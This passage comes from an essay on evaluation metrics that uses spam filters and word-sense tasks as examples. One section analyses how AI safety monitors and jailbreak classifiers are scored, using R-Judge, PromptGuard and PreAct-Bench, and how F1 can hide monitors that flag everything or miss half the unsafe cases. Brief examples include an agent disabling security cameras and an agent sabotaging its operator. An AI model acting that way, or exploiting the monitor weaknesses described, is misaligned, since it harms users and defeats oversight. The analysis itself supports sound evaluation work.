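Bucur, Cosma and Dinu (2021), in *Sequence-to-Sequence Lexical Normalization with Multilingual Transformers*, write the rate in counts:

error reduction rate = (TP − FP) / (TP + FN)

TP is the number of words that the system repairs, FP is the number of correct words that it spoils, and TP + FN is the number of words that needed repair. The two definitions agree because, compared with leave-as-is, each repair adds one correct word and each spoiled word removes one. They agree only if a wrong change to a word that needed changing counts as a false negative. With the 60 corrections and 20 wrong changes from the earlier example, the rate is 0.60 if the wrong changes are counted that way and 0.50 if they count as false positives.

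The version in counts also shows that, when the baseline gets every easy case right and every hard case wrong, the rescaled score is the number of hard cases the system gets right minus the number of easy cases it gets wrong, all divided by the number of hard cases. A system with a rescaled accuracy of 0.6 must therefore have gotten at least 60% of the hard cases right. A score of 0 is less informative, because the system may have matched the baseline on every case or may have gotten as many easy cases wrong as hard cases right. Separate scores for the hard and easy cases would show which happened. Bucur and colleagues name a similar weakness, that the rate doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

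Rescaling changes results most on test sets like set C. Suppose a new filter catches 40 of the 100 disguised messages and otherwise does what the keyword rule does.

| | TP | FP | FN | F1 | Rescaled F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 4,900 | 0 | 100 | 0.990 | 0 |
| New filter | 4,940 | 0 | 60 | 0.994 | 0.40 |
| Perfect filter | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1 |

Solving 40% of the difficult part of the task moves F1 by 0.004, which many readers would dismiss as noise. The rescaled score moves by 0.40. (It is slightly more than 0.40 before rounding, because F1 doesn't rise in a perfectly straight line as misses turn into hits. For accuracy the figure is exactly 0.40.)

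The same calculation widens the gaps between the word-sense scores that Philippov and colleagues report. ConSeC is a specialised system from 2021, and the other four are general language models.

| System | Accuracy (%) | Rescaled against "first sense" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.6 | 0.89 |
| ConSeC | 84.9 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.7 | 0.55 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 64.0 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | −0.07 |

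Llama-3.1-8B was given a list of senses with the most common first, and would have scored higher by answering "1" every time. Readers can't tell this from an accuracy of 58.8% on a task with many options per word.

F1 can hide the same failure in lexical normalization. In Buaphet and colleagues' tests on Korean, Samuel and Straka's competition-winning system had an F1 of 0.25, compared with 0 for leave-as-is. But its error reduction rate was −0.02, meaning its output had slightly more errors than the original text. A pipeline built around GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.08 and an error reduction rate of −0.09. An F1 that counts only the words needing change ranks both systems above leave-as-is, even though both added more errors than they fixed.

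A variant of rescaling tests whether a complicated method was worth the trouble. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, define simple baseline strength as

(simple baseline − trivial predictor) / (published method − trivial predictor)

A trivial predictor gives a constant answer or applies a fixed rule, such as always naming the largest class. If it scores 0.50, a simple model scores 0.88 and a published neural network scores 0.90, the simple model's strength as a baseline is (0.88 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.95. A value near 1 counts against the published method, because the simple model achieves nearly all of its gain over the trivial predictor.

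Ellington and colleagues took 36 prediction tasks from papers in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals that had each presented a new deep learning method. They had Claude Opus 5 write five baselines for each task, with no pretrained models and at most 30 minutes of running time on ordinary processors. The median strength was 0.955, and on 12 of the tasks the baseline matched or beat the published method. Some of these programs were simple only in a loose sense, since 47 of the 157 that produced a score used a neural network library. For most tasks, Claude could also read the published score in the documentation. The comparison still reflects poorly on the published methods, whose developers had far more than half an hour.

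### Rescaling magnifies noise and depends on the baseline

Rescaling divides by a small number, so it magnifies chance differences between scores as well as real ones. In a test set of 1,000 words of which 70 need changing, getting one more word right raises accuracy by 0.1 points and error reduction by 1.4 points. On set C, catching one more disguised message raises F1 by about 0.0001 and the rescaled score by about 0.01.

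Rescaling doesn't make a comparison between two systems on one test set any less reliable, because it stretches the real difference and the noise by the same factor. But averaging rescaled scores over several test sets is a problem, because scores on the sets with the fewest hard cases swing the most. In the 2021 competition, a system called MaChAmp had an error reduction rate of −312.9% on Italian, where 7.3% of words need changing. That is an accuracy of roughly 70%, compared with 93% for leaving the text alone. The result is poor, but the rescaled figure is so extreme that it pulls the system's average over 12 data sets down to −21.3%. Without Italian, the average would be +5.3%.

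Wrong labels also have a larger effect on the rescaled score. Philippov and colleagues scored the same GPT-5.5 answers before and after the lexicographers corrected the labels. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 95.6%, while the score rescaled against the most-frequent-sense rule, whose own score hardly changed, rose from 0.79 to 0.89. On a test set with few hard cases, a handful of wrong labels among them can make a perfect rescaled score impossible.

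The choice of baseline matters even more. The GPT-4o pipeline of Buaphet and colleagues removes 69.4% of the errors that leave-as-is makes on English. A slightly less idle baseline looks up each word in the training data and substitutes its most frequent replacement there. This lookup table removes 64.9% of the errors by itself. Measured against the table, the pipeline's score drops from 0.69 to

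(0.694 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) ≈ 0.13

On set C, the new filter's F1 of 0.994 rescales to 0.98 against "always positive" and 0.40 against the keyword rule. Both figures are correct. The first is the benefit over having no system, and the second is the benefit over a system that a student could write in an afternoon. An author can inflate a rescaled score by choosing a weak baseline, so the score means little unless the author names the baseline and gives its raw score.

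Ellington and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the trivial predictor in this way. They add that equal increases in the rescaled score may not be equally useful in practice.

### When rare cases should count for little

F1 gives every positive item the same weight, so a type of case that makes up 1% of the positives can hardly affect it. This is arguably the right behaviour. If one in fifty of the spam messages users receive is disguised, a filter that misses only those still catches 98% of the spam, and giving it a rescaled score of 0 would be absurd.

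Lexical normalization offers some support for this view. The competition's organisers also measured whether normalizing posts helped a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. The parser's average score over seven collections of social media text rose from 62.45 on the untouched posts to 64.17 after Samuel and Straka's system had removed 67% of the errors. The lookup table, with an average error reduction of 38%, achieved half of that 1.72-point gain.

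However, the average hides how widely the importance of the rare words varied between texts. On one English collection, the winning system raised the parser's score from 53.6 to 58.6, but on another it lowered the score from 60.0 to 59.1.

It also depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose two filters on set C each miss 100 spam messages and never flag ordinary mail. One misses the 100 disguised messages, and the other misses 100 of the obvious ones. An obvious message wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, which we count as 1 unit of harm, while a disguised one tricks people out of money, which we count as 1,000. With no filter, the 4,900 obvious messages and 100 disguised ones would do 4,900 + 100,000 = 104,900 units of harm.

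| | F1 | Cost of the missed messages | Share of the total cost prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the 100 disguised messages | 0.990 | 100,000 | 4.7% |
| Misses 100 obvious messages | 0.990 | 100 | 99.9% |

F1 can't tell these filters apart, and neither can accuracy, because their confusion matrices are identical. If an error on a hard case costs k times as much as one on an easy case, the hard cases carry a share of the total cost equal to

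hk / (1 − h + hk)

With h = 0.02, this share is 2% when all errors count equally (k = 1) and 6% when errors on hard cases count three times as much (k = 3). It reaches 50% at k = 49 and 95% at k = 1,000.

The defence of F1 therefore holds when errors on hard cases do about as much harm as other errors and the test set contains hard cases in the proportion that users will encounter. A typo corrector that fails on unusual slang probably meets both conditions. A spam filter fails the second, because once it blocks the obvious messages, spammers have a reason to send disguised ones. If half of all spam becomes disguised, the keyword rule's F1 falls from 0.990 to 0.667.

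The defence also fails if a test is meant to show which systems are more capable, since the frequent cases may not distinguish them. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests language models on rare words, found that the gap between the best and worst models was up to 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words as on the most frequent ones.

Few developers can say exactly how bad each kind of error is, but it is often enough to know roughly how much worse one kind would have to be to change which system is better. Blevins and Zettlemoyer retrained BEM so that rare senses influenced training as much as common ones. F1 on less frequent senses rose by 4.4 points and F1 on the most frequent sense fell by 4.6, so the overall score dropped from 79.0% to 77.6%. Since about 35% of the items have a less frequent sense, the retrained version is better for anyone who considers an error on a rare sense more than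 about twice as bad as an error on a common one. Ranking the two versions by overall F1 amounts to assuming that both errors are equally bad.

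## Two AI safety tests on which "always unsafe" scores well

Tests of AI safety monitors usually make "unsafe" the positive class. A monitor that labels everything unsafe never misses a danger, but it is useless because it blocks all legitimate work. Its F1 is still respectable on a test with nearly balanced classes, and almost perfect on a test where 97% of the items are malicious.

### R-Judge

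An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests whether language models identify when an agent has done something risky. Each item is a record of a user's request, the agent's actions and their results. In one record, a user who is leaving home asks the agent to turn off the electrical devices, and the agent turns off the security cameras too. The model under test writes an analysis and then labels the record safe or unsafe. The leaderboard ranks models by F1.

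Yuan and colleagues tried to balance the classes, partly by rewriting unsafe records as safe ones, and 52.7% of their 569 records are unsafe. The only trivial baseline they reported was a coin flip, with an F1 of 0.513. Of the 11 models they tested, GPT-4o came first with 0.745 and Llama-3-8B second with 0.610. "Always unsafe" would have placed second with 0.690.

The coin flip was also too weak a baseline for identifying some poor models. Llama-2-7b had an F1 of 0.537, slightly above the coin flip. But its published results imply that it caught 67% of the unsafe records and cleared only 8% of the benign ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.38, well below the 0.5 that a method with no skill would get. Llama-2-13b had an F1 of 0.548 and a balanced accuracy of 0.43.

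*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) audited R-Judge and three other agent safety benchmarks. It had valid R-Judge results for 21 models released in 2024 and 2025. The current version of R-Judge has 571 records, 301 unsafe and 270 benign, so always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 602 / 872, or 0.690. Five of the 21 models scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57.

Two models that scored just above the constant baseline behave in almost opposite ways. In the table below, recall is calculated from the published specificity and balanced accuracy, and the F1 of Llama-3.1-8B from its recall and specificity.

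| Method | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | about 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.702 |

Llama-3.1-8B calls nearly everything unsafe and clears only about 11 of the 270 benign records. o3-mini clears about 262 of them but misses about 134 of the 301 unsafe records. Both models' F1 scores are within 0.012 of the "always unsafe" baseline's, a difference smaller than the typical standard error of an F1 score in this audit (0.018). o3-mini's balanced accuracy is at least 0.24 higher than that of Llama-3.1-8B or the baseline.

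This doesn't make o3-mini a good monitor, since it misses almost half of the unsafe records. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest balanced accuracy in the audit's main comparison, at 0.85, and its F1 works out at about 0.86. F1 can therefore reflect good performance on both classes, but it is much less informative about models that do well on only one.

A larger test set would not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split the records in half and compared the models' F1 scores on the two halves. The correlation was 0.96 after correcting for each half being shorter than the full test. F1 ranks the models consistently, but the ranking partly reflects how readily a model labels records "unsafe".

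Wang and colleagues say that all five models below the floor can tell unsafe records from benign ones. The evidence is thin for at least one of them, Claude 3 Haiku. Its balanced accuracy is 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02 given the number of records, so it may be no better than chance. The claim is better supported for GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral-Nemo, whose balanced accuracies are 0.59 and 0.63. Both have some skill but still get a lower F1 than labeling every record unsafe would.

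The choice of metric also affects how closely R-Judge appears to track general knowledge. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, have a rank correlation of 0.76 with R-Judge F1, 0.71 with balanced accuracy and only 0.16 with specificity. Specificity isn't a suitable replacement for F1, however, because a monitor that calls every record safe has perfect specificity.

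The audit is limited because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once, and the 21 models are old enough that the current best ones may easily score above the floor. The floor is exact for this version of the benchmark, regardless of which models are tested. It still matters because researchers continue to use R-Judge, for example to test safety monitors in *StepGuard* (2026).

### A jailbreak test that is 97% malicious

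A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a language model ignore its safety rules. Many companies put a small classifier in front of their model to catch such prompts. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares such classifiers on prompts from nine public collections. It sets aside five of the collections for a separate test of how well the classifiers handle unfamiliar attacks.

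This held-out-source test has 3,196 malicious prompts and 100 benign ones, although the nine collections together are 55% malicious. The imbalance comes from splitting the data by source, because only one of the five held-out collections supplied any benign prompts. "Always unsafe" has an F1 of 6,392 / 6,492, or 0.985.

PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier from Meta, scored 0.984. Mamba-130M, a small neural network that Majhi and colleagues trained themselves, scored 0.981. A reader who saw only these scores would probably think both classifiers were excellent and PromptGuard was slightly better.

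Their confusion matrices can be worked out from other results in the paper:

- PromptGuard flagged all 100 benign prompts, so it has 100 false positives and no true negatives. Its recall rounds to 1.000, which means that it missed at most one attack.
- Mamba cleared 58 of the benign prompts and flagged the other 42.
- There were 59 prompts that only Mamba classified correctly. Of these, 58 are the benign prompts it cleared, so the last one is the single attack that PromptGuard missed.
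- There were 81 prompts that only PromptGuard classified correctly. They must all be attacks, because PromptGuard got every benign prompt wrong. Mamba therefore missed 81 attacks.

| Method | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 3,196 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0.985 | 0.50 | undefined |
| PromptGuard | 3,195 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.984 | 0.50 | −0.003 |
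| Mamba | 3,115 | 81 | 42 | 58 | 0.981 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

These counts reproduce the published precision, recall and F1 of both classifiers. Mamba's balanced accuracy is the average of a recall of 3,115 / 3,196, or 0.975, and a specificity of 0.58. Its MCC is

(3,115 × 58 − 42 × 81) / √(3,157 × 3,196 × 100 × 139) ≈ 0.47

The four numbers under the root are the counts of prompts that Mamba flagged, malicious prompts, benign prompts and prompts that Mamba cleared. PromptGuard's MCC is very close to 0, as expected of a classifier that gives nearly every prompt the same label.

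Mamba has the lowest F1 of the three methods, although it is the only one that tells the classes apart on this test. Training it for longer would barely have raised its F1 above the floor. Majhi and colleagues tested several saved versions of the network, and the best had an F1 of 0.986, only about 0.001 above the floor.

Majhi and colleagues rightly report the always-positive score next to their results and warn that F1 is not enough on this test. They also say that PromptGuard and Mamba are not interchangeable. But their conclusion lists Mamba's F1 of 0.981 as a main result without repeating the always-positive score.

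### Why the paired test found no significant difference

Majhi and colleagues also compared Mamba and PromptGuard with McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two classifiers on the same items. The test uses only the items that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong, as described in *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI. Of the 140 such items here, 59 favour Mamba and 81 favour PromptGuard. If each item were equally likely to favour either classifier, a split at least this uneven would occur 7.6% of the time (p = 0.076), which is above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

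The result looks very different when the prompts are separated by class.

| Prompts | Only Mamba correct | Only PromptGuard correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 benign | 58 | 0 |
| 3,196 malicious | 1 | 81 |
| All 3,296 | 59 | 81 |

Mamba is far better on benign prompts, and PromptGuard is better on malicious ones. Each difference has a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ when tested separately, but the two nearly cancel when pooled because they are in opposite directions and happen to involve similar numbers of prompts.

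The pooled test compares the two classifiers' accuracy, which depends on the mix of classes just as F1 does. It found only weak evidence of a difference in accuracy, which doesn't show that the classifiers behave alike. According to *Compbdt*, a program for comparing diagnostic tests, medical researchers traditionally test for differences in recall and specificity separately, which avoids this problem.

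### How far to trust the jailbreak results

The balanced accuracy of 0.78 is less certain than the size of the test set suggests, because half of it is specificity, which was measured on only 100 benign prompts. Allowing for chance, Mamba's specificity could plausibly be from 0.48 to 0.68, which puts its balanced accuracy between about 0.73 and 0.83. The benign prompts also all come from one collection, so performance on other benign prompts could fall outside this range.

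Majhi and colleagues also don't say clearly which prompts they used to train Mamba. They prepared one training set from all nine collections and another from only the four that were not held out. If they used the first, Mamba may have trained on some of the test prompts, and its scores would overstate how well it handles unfamiliar attacks.

PromptGuard may have been at an unfair disadvantage because Majhi and colleagues counted both its "injection" and "jailbreak" labels as unsafe. Meta's model card, *Prompt-Guard-86M*, recommends only the jailbreak label for user prompts. The injection label is for third-party text, such as web pages, where any instruction to the model is suspicious. On Meta's own out-of-distribution jailbreak test, PromptGuard wrongly flagged only 3.9% of benign prompts. Its successor, described in Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, has no injection label.

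The 100 false alarms may therefore reflect how Majhi and colleagues used PromptGuard more than how good it is. This makes the F1 of 0.984 more worrying, because a company that made the same mistake and checked only F1 on a similar test set could deploy a filter that blocks every user and think it was nearly perfect.

### How class balance changes what it takes to beat the floor

A short calculation shows why skilled models fall below the floor on both tests. Suppose a test has P positive items and N negative ones. A classifier that misses FN positives and correctly clears TN negatives has a higher F1 than "always positive" if

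2(P − FN) / (2P + N − FN − TN) > 2P / (2P + N)

Multiplying out and simplifying gives

TN > FN × (P + N) / P, or TN > FN / π

On R-Judge, 1/π is about 1.9, so to match the floor a model has to clear about 1.9 benign records for each unsafe record it misses. o3-mini missed about 134, so it had to clear at least 255. It cleared about 262, and its F1 ended up just above the floor. On the jailbreak test, 1/π is only 1.03, but Mamba missed 81 unsafe prompts, so it had to clear at least 84 of the 100 benign prompts. It cleared 58, so its F1 fell below the floor.

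The share of negatives therefore limits how many positives a classifier can miss and still beat the constant baseline. On R-Judge, where that baseline scores 0.690, a model with no false alarms can miss up to 47% of the unsafe records and still beat it. This leaves good models plenty of room to score higher, but models that flag cautiously and miss many unsafe records still score below the baseline. On the jailbreak test, where the baseline scores 0.985, a classifier with no false alarms can miss only 3% of the attacks, which leaves almost no room to score higher.

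Majhi and colleagues also ran the same two classifiers on their main test, which mixes prompts from all nine collections and has more balanced classes. It has 3,168 malicious prompts and 2,756 benign ones, so the floor, the F1 from calling every prompt unsafe, is 0.697.

| Test | Floor | PromptGuard F1 | Mamba F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% malicious | 0.985 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| 53% malicious | 0.697 | 0.703 | 0.960 |

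PromptGuard again flagged nearly everything, including about 95% of the benign prompts, but here its F1 was 0.703, compared with 0.984 on the other test. Class balance explains this difference, since PromptGuard behaved nearly the same way on both tests. McNemar's test also shows the problem, with 2,533 prompts that only Mamba got right and 127 that only PromptGuard did. Class balance may not explain all of Mamba's lead, because the prompts themselves also differ between the tests.

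Most prompts in real use are likely to be harmless. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) makes this point about filters that screen everything an agent's tools return. It therefore reports how many attacks a filter catches when it flags 1% of benign items. Suppose Mamba kept its recall of 0.975 and specificity of 0.58 on 10,000 prompts, of which 100 were malicious. It would catch about 97 attacks and block about 4,160 legitimate prompts. Its balanced accuracy would still be 0.78, but its F1 would fall from 0.981 to about 0.04.

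## Choose a metric by where the rare cases lie

If only 1% of prompts were malicious, about 98% of the prompts Mamba blocks would be legitimate, and its balanced accuracy would not reflect this. Balanced accuracy is low for a monitor that labels everything unsafe, but it can be high for one whose alarms are mostly false. When unsafe prompts are rare, those false alarms do lower F1. A designer therefore needs to know whether the rare cases are negatives, positives or a subgroup within a class before choosing a metric.

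### Five more metrics

Five other metrics often come up as replacements for F1. All of them depend on true negatives as well as the other three counts.

| Metric | What it is | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | Recall minus the share of negatives wrongly flagged | recall + specificity − 1 |
| Geometric mean | Geometric mean of recall and specificity | √(recall × specificity) |
| MCC | Correlation between predicted and true labels | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)) |
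| Cohen's kappa | Accuracy beyond chance, as a share of the most that is possible | (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) |
| P4 | Harmonic mean of precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value | 4 × TP × TN / (4 × TP × TN + (TP + TN)(FP + FN)) |

J, also known as informedness, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the two metrics rank methods identically. J is 0 for a method with no skill and 1 for a perfect one. The geometric mean penalizes a gap between recall and specificity more than balanced accuracy does. With a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, the geometric mean is 0.71 and balanced accuracy is 0.75. If specificity falls to 0, the geometric mean is 0 and balanced accuracy is 0.5.

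"Chance" in the formula for kappa is the accuracy expected if a method's labels were randomly reassigned among the items. The spam filter from the first confusion matrix flags 17% of messages, and 10% are spam, so chance is 0.10 × 0.17 + 0.90 × 0.83, or 0.764. Its accuracy of 0.890 gives a kappa of 0.126 / 0.236, or 0.53, and its MCC is 0.56. Kappa and MCC always have the same sign, and MCC is never closer to zero than kappa, as Opitz points out in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*.

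Negative predictive value, the last component of P4, is the share of negative predictions that are correct. P4 is the harmonic mean of its four components, and a single low value makes a harmonic mean low, so P4 is high only if all four are high.

The next table shows scores for the trivial methods from the earlier comparison: flagging nothing on set A, flagging everything on set B and applying the keyword rule on set C.

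| Metric | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.990 |
| Macro F1 | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.990 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |
| MCC | undefined | undefined | 0.980 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0.980 |
| P4 | 0 | 0 | 0.990 |

MCC is 0/0 on sets A and B because the method never predicts one of the two labels, and a correlation is undefined unless both variables vary. Many programs return 0 in this case, which is also the expected MCC of random guessing. P4 has a similar problem when calculated from its four component metrics, since precision is 0/0 on set A and negative predictive value is 0/0 on set B. The formula in terms of true and false positives and negatives gives 0 for both sets.

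### When negatives are rare

On set B, the constant baseline gets a recognisably poor score on every metric in the table except F1, and on F1 too if ordinary mail is the positive class. On these metrics, it also scores below a filter with real skill, such as the one that correctly classifies 95% of each class.

| Metric on set B | Flags everything | 95% correct on each class |
|---|---|---|
| F1, spam positive | 0.995 | 0.974 |
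| F1, ordinary mail positive | 0 | 0.275 |
| Macro F1 | 0.497 | 0.625 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Youden's J | 0 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.95 |
| MCC | undefined | 0.38 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.26 |
| P4 | 0 | 0.43 |

How good the 95% filter looks depends on the metric. Balanced accuracy, J and the geometric mean depend only on recall and specificity, so they would be the same on a balanced test set. The others fall because most of the messages the filter passes as ordinary are spam.

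Macro F1 is the least convenient of these. Its floor is low, at most 0.5 for two classes, but its value for a skilled filter still depends on prevalence. Some people use the name for another formula, which averages precision and recall over the classes and then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the 95% filter, this second formula gives 0.720 instead of 0.625, and Opitz cites a proof that the gap can reach 0.5. In a 2023 competition, one team found out too late that the organisers were using the other formula.

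Balanced accuracy also has a drawback on a test set like this. Half of the score depends on the 100 ordinary messages, so each one counts as much as 99 spam messages. If two of those 100 are actually mislabelled spam, a perfect filter scores no more than about 0.99, and a few unrepresentative examples can change how filters rank. The remedy is to collect more ordinary messages, because changing the metric only makes the uncertainty visible.

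### When positives are rare

The same 95% filter on set A, the ordinary mailbox, finds 95 of the 100 spam messages and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, but its precision is 95 / 590, or 0.16, so five out of six messages in the spam folder don't belong there. F1 is 0.28 and MCC is 0.38.

Someone who read only the balanced accuracy would think the product was nearly finished. F1 is the better warning here, and its floor is only 0.02.

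The less useful of two filters can also have the higher balanced accuracy. Suppose a more cautious filter has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99.

| Filter on set A | Spam found | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 95 | 495 | 0.950 | 0.275 | 0.38 |
| Cautious | 80 | 99 | 0.895 | 0.573 | 0.59 |

The eager filter finds 15 more spam messages but raises 396 more false alarms, or about 26 for each extra find. It scores higher on balanced accuracy because, with 99 negatives for every positive, one missed spam message lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms. Few email users would accept 26 false alarms per extra find, but that rate might be well worth accepting in a monitor that looks for an AI agent sabotaging its operator.

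### Precision at a stated base rate

Test sets often contain far more positives than real use does, because rare events are hard to collect. Precision measured on such a test set is then too high. But recall and specificity, if they carry over, are enough to calculate what precision would be at another prevalence π:

precision at π = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity))

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses this formula. In this benchmark, a monitor reads the opening steps of an AI agent's plan, cut off before anything overtly unethical happens, and predicts whether the plan will end in an unethical act. The paper assumes a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in real conversations with language models. At this base rate, a detector with 90% recall and 90% specificity would have a precision of only 44%, because in every 100 queries it would flag about 7 malicious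 ones and 9 harmless ones.

The test has balanced classes, so always answering "unethical" gives an F1 of 0.667. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-0.6B scored exactly 0.667 in all five of the benchmark's domains, which suggests that it flagged everything. Stronger models look quite different once we account for the base rate.

| Model | F1, average over domains | Recall | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
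| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 0.861 | 0.349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 0.692 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.445 |

Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 of the four and the lowest precision. Its false-alarm rate works out at about 14%, which lowers F1 only slightly on a balanced test, but in use two out of three alerts would be wrong. It would also rank first on balanced accuracy, at about 0.86 against 0.85 for GPT-5.4. The paper's targets are at least 75% recall and 70% precision, and no model in its main comparison met both.

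GPT-5.4's precision of 1.000 means that it raised no false alarms on the test, but no finite test can show that its true false-alarm rate is zero. If that rate were 0.5%, precision would be 0.92 at a base rate of 8% and 0.12 at a base rate of one in a thousand. The 8% is also a stand-in, as *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges, because it describes what users ask for, not how often agents misbehave. A designer who doesn't know the base rate can report precision at several base rates.

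### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Evaluators can also choose a false alarm rate that users can tolerate, such as 1%, and report the recall at that rate. This requires a method that gives each item a score, so that the evaluator can move the threshold until 1% of negatives are above it. "Always positive" can't score well on this metric because it has no threshold that flags only 1% of negatives.

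*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) reports recall at a 1% false-alarm rate for probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The paper studies how to train a probe for dishonesty or other misbehaviour when only a few real examples exist. In one experiment, probes were trained on one to ten spam emails and either an equal number of ordinary emails or many more. The extra ordinary emails raised this recall by 0.093 on average for the five best types of probe.

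They also tested those probes on text messages, which the probes had not seen in training. The extra negatives raised the area under the ROC curve, an average over all thresholds, by 0.012, but lowered recall at the 1% rate by 0.031. The probes ranked messages slightly better overall but caught slightly fewer positives at the strict threshold where a monitor would operate. Both differences are small, but someone who saw only the first would have wrongly concluded that the extra negatives made the probes better for deployment.

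A limit of 1% is not always strict. On set A it allows 99 false alarms, so even a filter that finds all 100 spam messages would have a precision of about half. On set B it allows one false alarm among the 100 ordinary messages, so one odd message determines the threshold. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) therefore limits the share of alerts that are false and maximises recall within that limit. This is closer to what a person reading the alerts cares about, but the result again depends on prevalence in the test set.

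### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Before choosing a threshold, researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds in a single score, the area under a curve. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For random scores, it is 0.5 at any prevalence. The area under the precision-recall curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and for random scores it equals the prevalence.

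Many people recommend the precision-recall curve for unbalanced data. The best-known argument for it is in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, by Saito and Rehmsmeier, and textbooks and guides repeat it. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still warns that the ROC area "can be deceptive under severe class imbalance", because when there are very many negatives, the false-alarm rate can be small even if there are many false alarms. For example, the 95% filter on set A is close to the ideal corner of the ROC plot, but five out of six of its alerts are false.

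Critics reply that precision-recall area mixes the quality of a classifier with the difficulty of the data. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 items, with 1%, 10% or 50% positives. Each classifier's typical ROC area stayed the same across these levels, but its precision-recall area changed drastically. The same point on a ROC curve corresponded to a precision of 0.87 with 10% positives and 0.39 with 1%. Subtracting the random baseline from the precision-recall area, or dividing by it, did not make the areas comparable, because the effect of prevalence depends on the shape of each classifier's curve.

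McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out what each metric rewards. Suppose a classifier ranks ten items, with the only two positives in second and fifth place. Each positive has a negative directly above it, so two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order.

| Ranking | Places of the positives | ROC area | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
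| Original | 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Upper pair corrected | 1 and 5 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Lower pair corrected | 2 and 4 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Each correction raises the ROC area by the same amount, but the one at the top of the ranking raises average precision five times as much as the other. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general. It arises because the precision-recall area divides the false-alarm rate at each threshold by the share of all items above that threshold, and this share is smallest at the top.

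Class imbalance alone is not a reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve. This metric suits a chemist who can test only the twenty most promising molecules, but not cancer screening, where the dangerous mistakes are positives with low scores. Hard positives, such as disguised spam, also tend to have low scores, so a developer who selects models by this metric has little incentive to improve performance on them.

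The same property can disadvantage groups in which positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly made whichever change most improved the chosen metric. Optimising the area under the precision-recall curve mostly helped the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it worsened the ranking within the 1% group. Optimising the area under the ROC curve helped both groups. On four real data sets the effect was mild, and results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, so the theoretical argument is stronger than the empirical one.

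They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that called the precision-recall area better for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

The two sides agree on nearly all the facts. The ROC area measures how well a classifier separates the classes, and precision measures how often an alert is correct at a particular prevalence. McDermott and colleagues are right that high-looking scores don't discredit a metric meant for comparing models, but they are a reason not to report that metric alone to a reader deciding whether to install a filter. The ROC area also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Richardson and colleagues suggest counting only the area where the false-alarm rate is below, say, 10%, which still doesn't depend on prevalence. In their simulation, this partial area separated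 two classifiers that had the same total area but performed very differently among their top-scoring items.

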